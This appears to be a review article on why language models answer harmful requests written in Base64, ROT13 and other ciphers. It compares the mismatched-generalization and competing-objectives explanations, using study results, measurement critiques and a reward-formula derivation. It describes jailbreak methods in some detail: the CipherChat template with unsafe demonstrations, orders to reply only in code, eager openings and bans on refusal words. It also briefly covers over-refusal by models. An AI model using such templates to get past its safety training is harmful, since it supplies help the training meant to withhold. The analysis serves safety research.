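# Competing objectives and game framing as explanations of encoded-input jailbreaks

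## How models are trained to refuse, and what an encoded request looks like

In an encoded-input jailbreak, a user writes a request in a cipher or an encoding, and a language model answers it even though it would refuse the same request in plain text. The weakness became widely known in 2023, when users and academics found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, would answer some requests in Morse code or Base64 that it refused in English. Researchers still disagree about why this works, and the disagreement depends on how developers train models, what a coded prompt contains besides the code, and how researchers count successes.

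### From next-word prediction to refusal

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it in stages, each with a different objective.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) conjecture in *Embers of Autoregression* that it shapes a model more than any later stage does. Pretraining rewards only accurate prediction of the next word across an enormous body of internet text, not being useful or careful. Given a question, a purely pretrained model may answer it or continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

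Instruction tuning trains this text predictor to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them from about 13,000 training prompts. The contractors then ranked competing outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model followed explicit constraints in instructions more reliably than its predecessor. Its ability to follow instructions also extended well beyond its training examples. It sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, which were very rare among the training prompts.

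Pretraining still influences the model during this process. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that the InstructGPT objective penalizes the model for drifting far from its earlier version and rewards it for still predicting pretraining text well, so the final model is a compromise between several goals.

Safety training adds one more goal, as developers collect requests for harmful help and reward the model for refusing them. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

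Newer safety training teaches models to do more than comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. The reward is the product of two scores, one between 0 and 1 for how well the reply keeps to the safety policy and another for how helpful it is. A dangerous reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare "I can't help" gets little. For a borderline request, the reply with the highest reward is therefore often a partial one, with general information and no operational detail. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this method in a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. This complicates measurement because such replies fit neither "refused" nor "complied".

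Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak as a prompt modified to draw out an on-topic answer to a request the model has learned to avoid. System prompts and demonstrations come up often in this research. A system prompt is a set of instructions, normally from the developer, that comes before the conversation and guides the model throughout. Demonstrations are example questions and answers placed in the prompt for the model to imitate. The model picks up the pattern from this text without any internal change.

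### Encodings and ciphers

An encoding is a public convention for writing data in other symbols, usually so that machines can store or transmit it. ASCII gives each letter a number. Base64 rewrites any data with an alphabet of 64 common characters, turning every three bytes into four characters. Neither uses a key, so anyone who knows the convention can decode the data.

A cipher is a substitution rule designed to hide a message from people who lack the key. The Caesar cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and that number is the key. ROT13 is the Caesar cipher with a shift of 13. Since the alphabet has 26 letters, applying ROT13 twice restores the original message.

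ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places through the alphabet, wrapping round at the end, and leaves spaces and punctuation unchanged. W becomes J, h becomes u, a becomes n and t becomes g, so "What" becomes "Jung". The question "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Senapr?" and the answer, "Paris", becomes "Cnevf".

| Form | The same question |
|---|---|
| Plain text | What is the capital of France? |
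| ROT13 | Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Senapr? |
| Caesar cipher, shift of 3 | Zkdw lv wkh fdslwdo ri Iudqfh? |
| ASCII codes (first word only) | 87 104 97 116 |
| Base64 | V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/ |

Models can read encoded text mainly because it is common online. McCoy and colleagues found that text with each letter shifted by 13 places (ROT13) is over 100 times more common online than text with a shift of 12, though the two are equally hard to decode in principle. GPT-4 decoded a ROT13 sentence perfectly, but when the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced a fluent, unrelated one. Familiarity cannot fully explain the ability, however. *Base64Bench* tests models on Base64, including strings of about 130 random characters that no model could have memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded these perfectly 58% of the time and encoded them perfectly 42% of the time. *Deciphering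 the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that working through a shift cipher one letter at a time also helps, though accuracy stayed far from perfect.

Models have always varied a good deal in their skill with ciphers. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got 36% of items exactly right at a shift of 12 under its best prompt, while three smaller open models got none. Writing in code can be harder than reading it. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1 could not produce legible ROT13 on request, even for a question about the capital of Hawaii, while Claude 3.5 Haiku could. These differences limit what coded prompts can do, because a model cannot comply with a request it cannot read.

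Deployed products may also use safety filters, which are separate programs that watch the conversation. When a filter blocks a message, that is little evidence of whether the model itself would have refused. In April 2026, the programming site Invent with Python (2026) sent chatbots a harmless ROT13 message asking them to use the name Christopher. OpenAI's 5.2 Instant model replied "Yes, Christopher." Anthropic's Claude service ended the chat, and a company help page on Sonnet 4.5's safety filters warned that Base64 strings and other cipher-like text can trigger them.

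### What surrounds the code

Few tests send the coded request alone. Most wrap it in a template, which means everything in the prompt except the request itself. A template may include:

- a role for the model, such as an expert in the code
- an explanation of how the code works
- an order to answer in the same code
- format rules, for instance on length, style or layout
- demonstrations, which may themselves be in code

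The best-known example is CipherChat, a test framework that Yuan, Jiao and colleagues introduced in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (2023). Its system prompt cast the model as a cipher expert, explained the cipher, told the model to converse in it, and gave three demonstrations with unsafe answers. It also told the model not to act as a translator, because models given coded text without such a prompt tended to just translate it.

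A harmless equivalent might describe the model as an expert in ROT13, explain the thirteen-place shift, require a one-word reply in ROT13, and give an example question about Italy with the answer "Ebzr" ("Rome"). The question about France would come last. Each of these additions could affect the reply. The explanation helps the model read the encoded question. Because the reply must be in code, an ordinary English refusal would violate the instructions. The example sets a pattern of answering questions.

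Suppose a model refuses a bare English request but answers the same request inside a full coded template. The template adds a role, an explanation, a reply format and examples as well as the encoding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* that such a comparison attributes the template's effect to the encoding. This confusion is the main reason researchers still dispute what causes these jailbreaks.

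### Counting what happened

Wei and colleagues labeled each reply by hand as a refusal, a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, or unclear if it was neither. Unclear replies include garbled text and answers to some other question, such as a bath bomb recipe from a model asked about a bomb. They labeled an answer harmful whether or not it was accurate. To check basic competence, they also ran a harmless question about unicorns through every attack.

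A very large share of responses to coded text can be unclear. Given 32 harmful requests in plain English, GPT-4 refused 94% and answered 3%. Given the same requests in ROT13, it refused 22%, answered 16% and gave unclear responses to the other 62%, so the drop in refusals mostly reflects a failure to understand the requests. A high refusal rate is also weak evidence of good judgement, because a model may refuse anything in an odd format. Some researchers therefore also report the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched benign requests in the same format.

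The CipherChat paper reports an unsafety rate, the share of all replies, intelligible or not, that a judge rates unsafe. It separately reports a validity rate, the share of replies that were natural and relevant. Counting only valid replies can reverse a comparison between models. On English crime-related requests in ASCII codes, the unsafety rate was 37.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68.3% for GPT-4, but only 48% of GPT-3.5's replies were valid, compared with all of GPT-4's. Dividing the unsafety rate by the validity rate gives roughly 78% for GPT-3.5 and 68% for GPT-4. This correction is rough because the validity rates come from samples of just 50 replies, but it suggests that much of GPT-3.5's apparent safety came from not understanding the requests.

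Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) stress in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate, despite its name, is the fraction of harmful goals an attacker achieves, not the fraction of attempts that work. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any one of several tries succeeds. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. One published comparison gave one method 392 tries and its rival a single try. Over 392 tries, a 1% chance of success per try becomes about 98%.

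The rate also depends on who or what judges the replies. Early studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted every reply without one as a success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) applied that method to attacks that translate requests into less common languages, and got a success rate of 96.0%. A stricter judge, which checked whether the reply was specific and convincing, gave 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Coded prompts can cause the same error, because a reply that only decodes the request contains no refusal phrase and would be counted as a success.

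Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, separates three things that automated judges often conflate: avoiding a refusal, producing toxic language, and fulfilling the request. Toxicity and fulfillment can occur separately, as in an insult that helps nobody or dangerous instructions that are worded politely. Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on a set of replies that contained no refusals. The human labels agreed with only 65% of the successes reported by the judge from JailbreakBench, a widely used test suite.

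Judges also err towards safety. Zhang and colleagues found that their refusal judge counted a reply as a refusal when the model had only repeated the coded text, while their jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of replies to ordinary harmless requests. Even when a judge correctly identifies a successful jailbreak, the reply may be of limited use, since *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that jailbreaks which get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. For these reasons, percentages from different studies of coded prompts are seldom comparable, and comparisons within one study, using one judge, are more reliable.

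### The two explanations

Wei and colleagues named the two main explanations for why models comply with encoded requests. Under mismatched generalization, a model complies because it can read and follow coded text that its safety training doesn't cover. Under competing objectives, it complies because its training to follow instructions or continue a text fluently outweighs its training to refuse.

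The competing-objectives and mismatched-generalization explanations differ on three questions. The first is whether the encoding causes the jailbreak or the same template would also succeed with the request in plain text. The second is whether the model recognises the request as harmful when it answers. The competing-objectives view can accept that it does, but the simplest version of mismatched generalization cannot. The third is whether developers should train models to refuse coded requests or to maintain a refusal when the surrounding instructions encourage compliance.

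## The view that safety training did not reach encoded text

Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model picks up many abilities that its developers never trained it to use safely. Wei and colleagues argue that encoded requests exploit this mismatched generalization.

Wei and colleagues argue that large models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 likely pick up Base64 during pretraining and learn to follow instructions written in it. They also argue that safety training likely contains nothing that looks as unnatural as a Base64 string, so the models would not have learned to refuse such instructions. The researchers could not inspect either model's training data or internal workings, and they describe their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

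On this view, a model is vulnerable to any kind of input that it can follow but in which it doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests. It can follow plain English and reliably refuses harmful requests written in it. Weak models can't follow Base64. Models become able to follow it as they improve, but they reliably refuse harmful requests encoded in it only if safety training extends to Base64.

The amount of data may not be the only reason that safety generalizes less widely than ability. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) studies the question in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. It shows that the mapping from a task to its best controller has a higher Lipschitz constant when safety is required, which means that a small change in the task can force a larger change in the correct behaviour. In the paper's experiments, a student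 model imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on a single task, but generalizing to other tasks was considerably harder with the safe teacher. Control problems are very different from ciphers, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a gap could persist even if developers collected much more safety data.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on the same requests

The best early evidence comes from comparing models of different ability. Wei and colleagues used 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's adversarial testing. They chose these sources because the developers had used such examples to guide safety training. In the Base64 prompt, they told the model that the request was in Base64 and asked it to reply in the same encoding.

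| Model | Form of request | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear | Harmless test question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Plain English | 3% | 97% | 0% | Correct |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% | Failed |
| GPT-4 | Plain English | 3% | 94% | 3% | Correct |
| GPT-4 | Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% | Correct |
| Claude v1.3 | Plain English | 0% | 100% | 0% | Correct |
| Claude v1.3 | Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% | Failed |

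GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one harmful answer in Base64, the same number as in plain English. Nearly all its other replies were unclear, and it could not answer the harmless question about unicorns either, so it was safe mainly because it could not read the request. GPT-4, the more capable model, could read Base64 and complied with 11 of the 32 requests, even though OpenAI had trained it more heavily to refuse than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

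The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of jailbreak, since role-play prompts in plain English worked much better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. The ability to read a prompt also doesn't explain every case in which GPT-4 did worse. When the prompt asked in plain English for a Wikipedia article on the harmful topic, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 38% of requests and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 3%, although GPT-3.5 Turbo understood the format well enough to answer the harmless question correctly. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the two models differ in size, training data and safety training.

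GPT-4 refused 21 of the 32 Base64 requests, and in one published transcript it decoded a request into English before refusing it. These refusals would be hard to explain if safety training had never reached Base64. Wei and colleagues make the weaker claim that GPT-4 follows Base64 instructions "with fewer safeguards".

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* supports this weaker version. The researchers sampled several replies to each unfamiliar jailbreak and evaluated the best one. Safety improved significantly with more samples, so the models could often produce a safe reply but did not do so consistently. The researchers conclude that refusal training teaches models to rely on superficial shortcuts. If so, a model may associate refusal with the usual appearance of a harmful request and be less likely to refuse when that appearance changes.

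### Safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues conclude from the Base64 results that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call safety-capability parity. They argue that a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it. The people who label training examples may also need help with such text. Capable models may eventually hide messages in ways that neither filters nor people notice.

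For the same reason, Wei and colleagues expected scale to make the problem worse. Larger models can follow instructions in more formats, and developers may not know about the new ones in advance. Formats can also be combined, so the number of possible inputs to defend against grows much faster than the number of formats. They wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, "but GPT-5 might be able to do so".

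Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested the point about filters in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, to decrypt harmless and harmful text in four simple ciphers, and measured how often it recovered the text exactly. GPT-4o recovered 42% of the harmful instructions with no filter, and 41% when Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, checked only the input. The figure fell to 5% when Llama Guard checked the output, which GPT-4o had by then turned into English. Another filter, which rejected statistically improbable text, blocked Caesar-cipher text regardless of its content, cutting exact decryption of harmless messages from 90% to 10%.

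These results fit the parity argument well. They also suggest that checking the output helps only when the filter can read it. In many encoded-input jailbreaks, the user asks for an encoded reply.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way for a model's safety checks to draw on the same abilities it uses to answer requests. OpenAI trained its o1 model on the text of its safety policies and taught it to reason about them before answering. In the published example, o1 receives a harmful request in ROT13, decodes it letter by letter in its reasoning, concludes that the user is trying to trick it, and refuses. The ability to decode ROT13, which makes the model vulnerable to such requests, also lets it check them. OpenAI reports that the training generalizes strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, though one transcript cannot show how often o1 caught encoded requests.

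### Refusing to decode and refusing to answer

Maskey and colleagues also asked whether a model's own safety training reaches ciphers. They separated two abilities that a single success rate combines: refusing a harmful instruction written in code, and suppressing harmful text in the output even when the instruction is innocent.

Maskey and colleagues asked five models from 2024 to decrypt text, giving an example for each cipher. The texts were harmless passages, harmful requests or short harmful responses. Decrypting a harmful request gives nobody dangerous information, so they count a refusal to do so as excessive caution. Decrypting a harmful response puts harmful text in the output, so they want the model to withhold it.

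Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 71% of the harmless texts exactly, against 46% of the harmful instructions and 51% of the harmful responses. GPT-4o's rates differed much less, at 48%, 42% and 47% respectively. Maskey and colleagues conclude that safety training does affect how models handle encrypted text, but unevenly, and that models tend to favour one of the two abilities over the other.

A lower exact-match rate can come from refusals or from mistakes of a letter or two. The other measure, BLEU, which scores overlapping words, helps distinguish the two, because small mistakes leave most words intact. On the Caesar cipher, Claude's exact matches fell from 99% on harmless text to 64% on harmful instructions, and its word overlap fell about as much, from 1.00 to 0.65, which looks like refusal. On Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet, its exact matches fell from 90% to 58% but its overlap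 fell only from 0.98 to 0.89, which looks more like small mistakes. GPT-4o's drop on the Caesar cipher also came mostly from small mistakes.

So by mid-2024 Claude's safety training had partly reached text in at least one common cipher. The experiment provides less evidence about jailbreaks, since a model that decrypts a harmful question may still refuse to answer it.

### What should happen if the view is right

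If models comply with encoded harmful requests because safety training did not cover encoded text, they should comply only once they can decode the format. They should do so without a role, game or other pressure from the surrounding prompt, and less often after developers add the format to their safety data.

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 fit the first prediction. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports evidence that fits it, though only in passing. None of the open models in that study could decode ROT13, so the study excluded it from the jailbreak tests as ineffective. Llama-3.1-8B was dropped from the Base64 test for the same reason. Two larger Qwen2.5 models could decode Base64, but only about a fifth of their responses passed a low threshold for harmfulness, so being able to read the request was not enough to make compliance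 common.

*When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set of figures on decoding and compliance. Its October 2025 version includes GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model with public weights. The researchers encoded 50 harmful requests in familiar ciphers, in less common or invented ones, and in 12 layered combinations. They recorded how often each model decoded the request and how often an automated judge rated the reply unsafe.

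| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English with a nudge: unsafe | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Base64: decoded / unsafe | 100% / 10% | 66% / 0% | 56% / 36% |
| ROT13: decoded / unsafe | 98% / 24% | 80% / 0% | 62% / 48% |
| Layered ciphers, highest of 12: unsafe | 78% | 8% | 72% |
| Layered ciphers, average of 12: unsafe | 45% | 2% | 60% |

Handa and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable to complex ciphers as they get better at reasoning. This fits GPT-4o, which decoded layered ciphers far better than the other non-reasoning models and was also easier to jailbreak with them than with single ciphers. The conclusion fits GPT-5 poorly, because GPT-5 was the most robust model in the study. Its headline rate of 8% is four requests out of 50 under the most successful of the 12 combinations.

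Wei and colleagues were right that GPT-5 might learn to follow ROT13. It decoded 80% of those requests but gave no unsafe replies to them. The smaller gpt-oss-20b decoded fewer and had an unsafe rate of 48%, so decoding skill alone doesn't determine how often a model complies. This is consistent with parity, which concerns the gap between a model's abilities and its safeguards, but it counts against the expectation that the gap must grow with each generation.

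The 72% for gpt-oss-20b is probably too high. Handa and colleagues note that this model's reasoning can contain harmful advice, which their judge often marked as unsafe. Some other figures are also hard to interpret. Llama-3.1-70B fully decoded none of the ROT13 requests, yet the judge marked 28% of its replies unsafe. Handa and colleagues think that models can infer a request from a partial decoding. A simpler explanation for this model may be a sentence in every prompt that nudged it towards an unsafe reply. That sentence alone produced unsafe replies to 48% of the plain-English requests.

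The nudges also make the study a poor test of the second prediction, that no pressure is needed. The nudge alone had no effect on GPT-4o, so the encoded prompts clearly added something, but they added decoding instructions as well as a cipher. CipherChat has the same problem, since its template includes a role and unsafe examples. Wei and colleagues ran a cleaner test, in which GPT-4 complied with 16% of requests sent in Base64 with no added instructions, against 3% in plain English. The difference is in the predicted direction but amounts to only about four requests.

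The clearest comparison for the third prediction comes from GPT-4o, which decoded Base64, ROT13 and two less familiar ciphers at similar rates, between 94% and 100%. Its unsafe rate was 10% for Base64 and 24% for ROT13, but 40% for each of the less familiar ciphers. Handa and colleagues suggest that developers had already included the well-known ciphers in safety training. The results for gpt-oss-20b did not fit this pattern. It decoded every request in one invented cipher but was less often unsafe there (26%) than on ROT13. The results also depend heavily on the set of requests used. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on Base64 rose to 51% with a different standard set.

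### An explanation that can fit any jailbreak

A successful jailbreak is, almost by definition, a prompt that safety training failed to handle, so anyone can say afterward that it lay outside the training distribution. Because this explanation can fit every successful jailbreak, developers can learn very little from it about which inputs will work next.

The original paper is open to this objection. Wei and colleagues apply mismatched generalization to ciphers, but also to synonyms, translations, unusual output formats and several unrelated requests in one prompt. They discuss style rules under competing objectives, but discuss unusual formats such as JSON under mismatched generalization, even though a request for JSON is also a style rule.

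In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) try to draw firmer boundaries by reserving mismatched generalization for regions of the pretraining data that safety data do not cover at all. They add a separate category, lack of robustness, for regions that safety data cover too thinly. The distinction is useful in principle, but outsiders can rarely see a developer's safety data, so they usually cannot tell whether it covers a format thinly or not at all.

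The meaning of "mismatched generalization" is easily broadened, as an April 2026 study shows. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa tested gpt-oss-20b on seven categories of harmful request. One technique alone, a layout contrasting good and bad answers, succeeded in one category. Adding an expert role and a demand that the model score its own answer raised the number to five categories. They present the result as evidence for mismatched generalization because, they argue, the model had learned to resist each technique separately but not in combination.

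The experiment doesn't isolate that cause. It uses a role and format demands but no encoding, and those should also work under the competing-objectives view. Shida and colleagues argue that several simultaneous tasks overload the model's safety reasoning, which is a claim about limited attention rather than training coverage. Of the three techniques, they report results only for the contrast layout on its own, so they don't show that the model resisted the other two separately. The layout and the self-scoring demand together reached five categories, and adding the role did not increase that total.

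The best reply to the objection is to make the claim before running the test. Researchers can choose an encoding, use harmless requests to confirm that a model can read it, and then send harmful requests with no surrounding template. If the model complies, they can add refusals in that encoding to its safety training. Compliance should then fall for that encoding, but much less for an equally readable one left out of the training. Pressure from instructions would be a poor explanation for this result, because the test prompts contain no instructions beyond the requests themselves.

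This test also requires a way to measure what safety training covered without relying on whether the model refuses. Otherwise the explanation is circular, because it infers coverage from refusal and then uses coverage to explain refusal. For example, when GPT-5 refuses ROT13, a defender of the view can say that OpenAI must have covered ROT13 by then. Handa and colleagues make roughly this assumption about common ciphers.

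Researchers can test this view on models with published training recipes. Zhang and colleagues tracked the small open model Tülu 3 through its later training stages and found that its harm gap rose by about the same amount for plain text (from 0.55 to 0.80) as for text written in lookalike letters (from 0.20 to 0.46). In that model, at least, the training did reach the disguised text, but the harm gap for disguised text remained about as far below the one for plain text as before.

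## The view that instructions and format rules outweigh refusal

In 2023, GPT-4 also answered some harmful requests written in ordinary English if the prompt added certain rules about how to reply. Those prompts contained no encoded text, so gaps in safety training's coverage of such text cannot explain why they worked. Wei and colleagues attribute their success to competing objectives.

A chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and avoid harm, and these goals usually don't conflict. Under the competing-objectives view, a jailbreak works by forcing the model to choose between a reply that safety training forbids and one that pretraining and instruction tuning have both made very unlikely. A model that complies with such a prompt may still refuse the same request when that request is sent alone.

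One example is an instruction to begin the reply with an enthusiastic sentence of agreement. Wei and colleagues suggest that two pressures act in turn. The model follows the instruction because it looks harmless, and developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions. Pretraining then favours continuing to comply, since people who agree enthusiastically rarely decline in the next sentence. Rules that ban the usual words of refusal depend more on instruction-following. They make the typical first words of a refusal less likely, so the model starts a different kind of reply and then tends to finish it.

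Later papers use the term "competing objectives" more loosely. Shida and colleagues describe a conflict between helpfulness and safety, and give the example of a user stating in the prompt that it is for research. A stated purpose works differently from a format rule because it can make the request itself seem less harmful. The original definition suits coded prompts better because they contain many format rules.

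### The argument from the training objective

Wei and colleagues argue that larger models will not remove the conflict, because it comes from the training objective. Their example is InstructGPT, on which they say OpenAI based GPT-4. In the objective that Ouyang and colleagues used, one weight, β, sets the size of the penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, and another, γ, sets the size of the bonus for predicting pretraining text. Safer behaviour improves the score on an objective like this only if the added reward is greater than the drift penalty and the lost prediction bonus combined. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model will sometimes follow its pretraining instead of behaving safely. They suggest that a full solution may require developers to build human values into pretraining.

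InstructGPT complicates this argument because it is a poor example of a model with strong safety training. During training, Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They waited until the final evaluations to ask their contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

They also wrongly describe the penalty as measuring drift from the base model. OpenAI measured drift from a version already trained to imitate the contractors' answers. If developers include refusals among those answers, that version already refuses, and the penalty helps preserve refusals.

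Developers still face a trade-off between following instructions and refusing. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model family, says the 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests. Google therefore worked on helpfulness and instruction-following for version 2.5, and warned that the change could affect its automated safety scores. Its staff reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged them to be overwhelmingly false alarms or minor.

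### Two ways to lose a refusal

If γ is zero, the training problem has an exact solution. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) for the same probability in the earlier version, and r(x, y) for the reward. For each prompt, training maximizes the average, over the model's own replies, of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Now define a candidate solution:

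π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible replies, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward turns the quantity to maximize into

β log Z(x) − β · (average of log[π(y | x) / π\*(y | x)])

The average in brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best possible model is π\*. Its probability for each reply is proportional to the earlier version's probability times exp(reward/β).

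To see what this implies for refusal, compare one refusing reply, a, with one complying reply, b. Z(x) cancels when one probability is divided by the other. If the reward is the sum of a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, then, leaving out x for brevity,

log[π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = { log[π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [h(a) − h(b)]/β } + [s(a) − s(b)]/β

If these are the only two replies, the left side is the log-odds of refusing. A log-odds of L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The reference-and-helpfulness term, in curly brackets, depends on how likely the earlier version was to refuse and on how helpful a refusal is compared with an answer. The last part is the safety term.

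The numbers in this table are invented to show how the two terms combine:

| Prompt | Reference-and-helpfulness term | Safety term | Log-odds of refusing | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | −2.2 | 5 | 2.8 | 94% |
| Plain request with strict format rules | −6.9 | 5 | −1.9 | 13% |
| Encoded request | −2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 | 15% |

Without a safety term, the model would refuse the plain request about 10% of the time. In competing objectives, format rules that penalize an ordinary refusal push the reference-and-helpfulness term down to −6.9, and the unchanged safety term is too small to offset the drop. In mismatched generalization, an encoding that safety training did not reach shrinks the safety term to 0.5 and leaves the reference-and-helpfulness term unchanged. Refusal falls to 13% in the first case and 15% in the second, so an outside observer cannot tell from the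 refusal rate which term changed.

The remedies differ, however. If developers double the safety term for plain text from 5 to 10, the model refuses the request with format rules 96% of the time. It still refuses the encoded request only 15% of the time, unless the training also covers encoded text.

The formula describes an ideal model. Real training only approximates it, less closely for prompts unlike the training data. The formula also assumes that developers add the scores for helpfulness and safety, and that a model either refuses or complies. It therefore fits o3, which Yuan and colleagues describe as trained to refuse, better than the later GPT-5, which was trained with multiplied scores and can give partial answers.

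### Rules tested in plain English

Wei and colleagues tested several kinds of rule on the same 32 harmful requests they used for Base64, and wrote control versions of two of the rules. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Instruction added to the plain-English request | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Begin with an eager, agreeable opening | 22% | 0% | 28% |
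| Control: begin with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Avoid the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% | 28% |
| Control: the same rules inverted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Follow limits on punctuation and vocabulary | 22% | 25% | 69% |
| Reply only in JSON, a data format, in short strings | 34% | 9% | 28% |

All three models correctly answered the harmless question about unicorns under every one of these instructions, so they understood the prompts.

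The controls are the best part of the experiment. The agreeable opening worked on seven requests and the neutral greeting on only two. They should have worked about equally well if GPT-4 had complied merely because its safety training did not cover prompts that dictate an opening. The difference fits the idea that the wording of the opening matters, because a refusal can easily follow a greeting. GPT-4 also gave no harmful answers under inverted rules, which invited it to consider apologizing or adding a disclaimer, although these had the same layout as the rules that worked on eight requests.

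With only 32 requests, some of these differences could be luck. If both sets of rules were equally effective, the chance of an eight-to-nothing split would be below 1% by a sign test, which counts only the requests where the two versions had different results. For GPT-4's two openings, the corresponding chance is between 6% and 18%, depending on how many requests succeeded with both. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results are stronger evidence that the opening matters, at nine requests to one.

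The inverted rules are also an imperfect control because they encourage refusal. They show that instructions can push a model either way, but not how it would react to rules unrelated to refusal. A better control would ban an equally long list of irrelevant words. The punctuation and JSON rules had no controls, even though the JSON rule worked best on GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues attribute the effect of style rules to the way models usually refuse. In 2023 a typical refusal was a polite, professional paragraph, which is hard to write without long words. A short refusal in simple words would still obey the rule, but models had been trained less on such refusals. In the formula, this lowers π_ref(a), the earlier version's probability of a refusal that fits the rules.

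Claude v1.3 gave no harmful answers after the agreeable opening, but it gave eight under the punctuation and vocabulary rules. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play, and the opening they required had a theatrical tone, which may be why it failed. If so, Claude's result reflects training against one style of prompt more than a general ability to resist instructions.

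These models are now several generations old, and some of the prompts stopped working quickly. *StrongREJECT* tested 17 published jailbreaks, several of them from Wei and colleagues, on a June 2023 version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. A first look showed that few worked, so the study added Dolphin, a model whose makers had trained away its safeguards, to get enough harmful answers to study.

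### An order to answer only in code

Coded prompts often include an instruction to answer only in code. This could work like a ban on the words of refusal, because a refusal in ordinary English would lose the reward for following instructions. A refusal in code would follow the instruction, but web text and the contractors' answers probably contain few examples of one. Both effects lower the reference-and-helpfulness term. An explicit ban on translating or leaving the code lowers it further, because it also rules out decoding the request and then discussing it in English.

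Telling the model to answer in Base64 had little effect on its own. When Wei and colleagues added this instruction to requests in plain English, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to two of the 32 requests and Claude v1.3 to one. Without the instruction, GPT-4 gave one. In one published transcript, Claude replied in Base64 but rejected the premise of the harmful question, so the instruction did not stop it from objecting. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced mostly unclear text.

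The instruction may matter more when the request is also encoded. Wei and colleagues found that the combination worked far better than either part alone, and they suggest that the words a model has already written influence whether it refuses. If those words are in Base64, they may provide weaker cues for refusal. Competing objectives no longer fully explain the effect, because a model might recognise harm less well in its own encoded output, which would also shrink the safety term.

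### Conflict in training and conflict in the model

Training objectives shape a network's weights during training and then play no further part, so a conflict between them does not by itself mean that the model weighs two goals when it answers. The formula adds two terms, but a model's behavior could fit the formula without the model having a separate part for each term.

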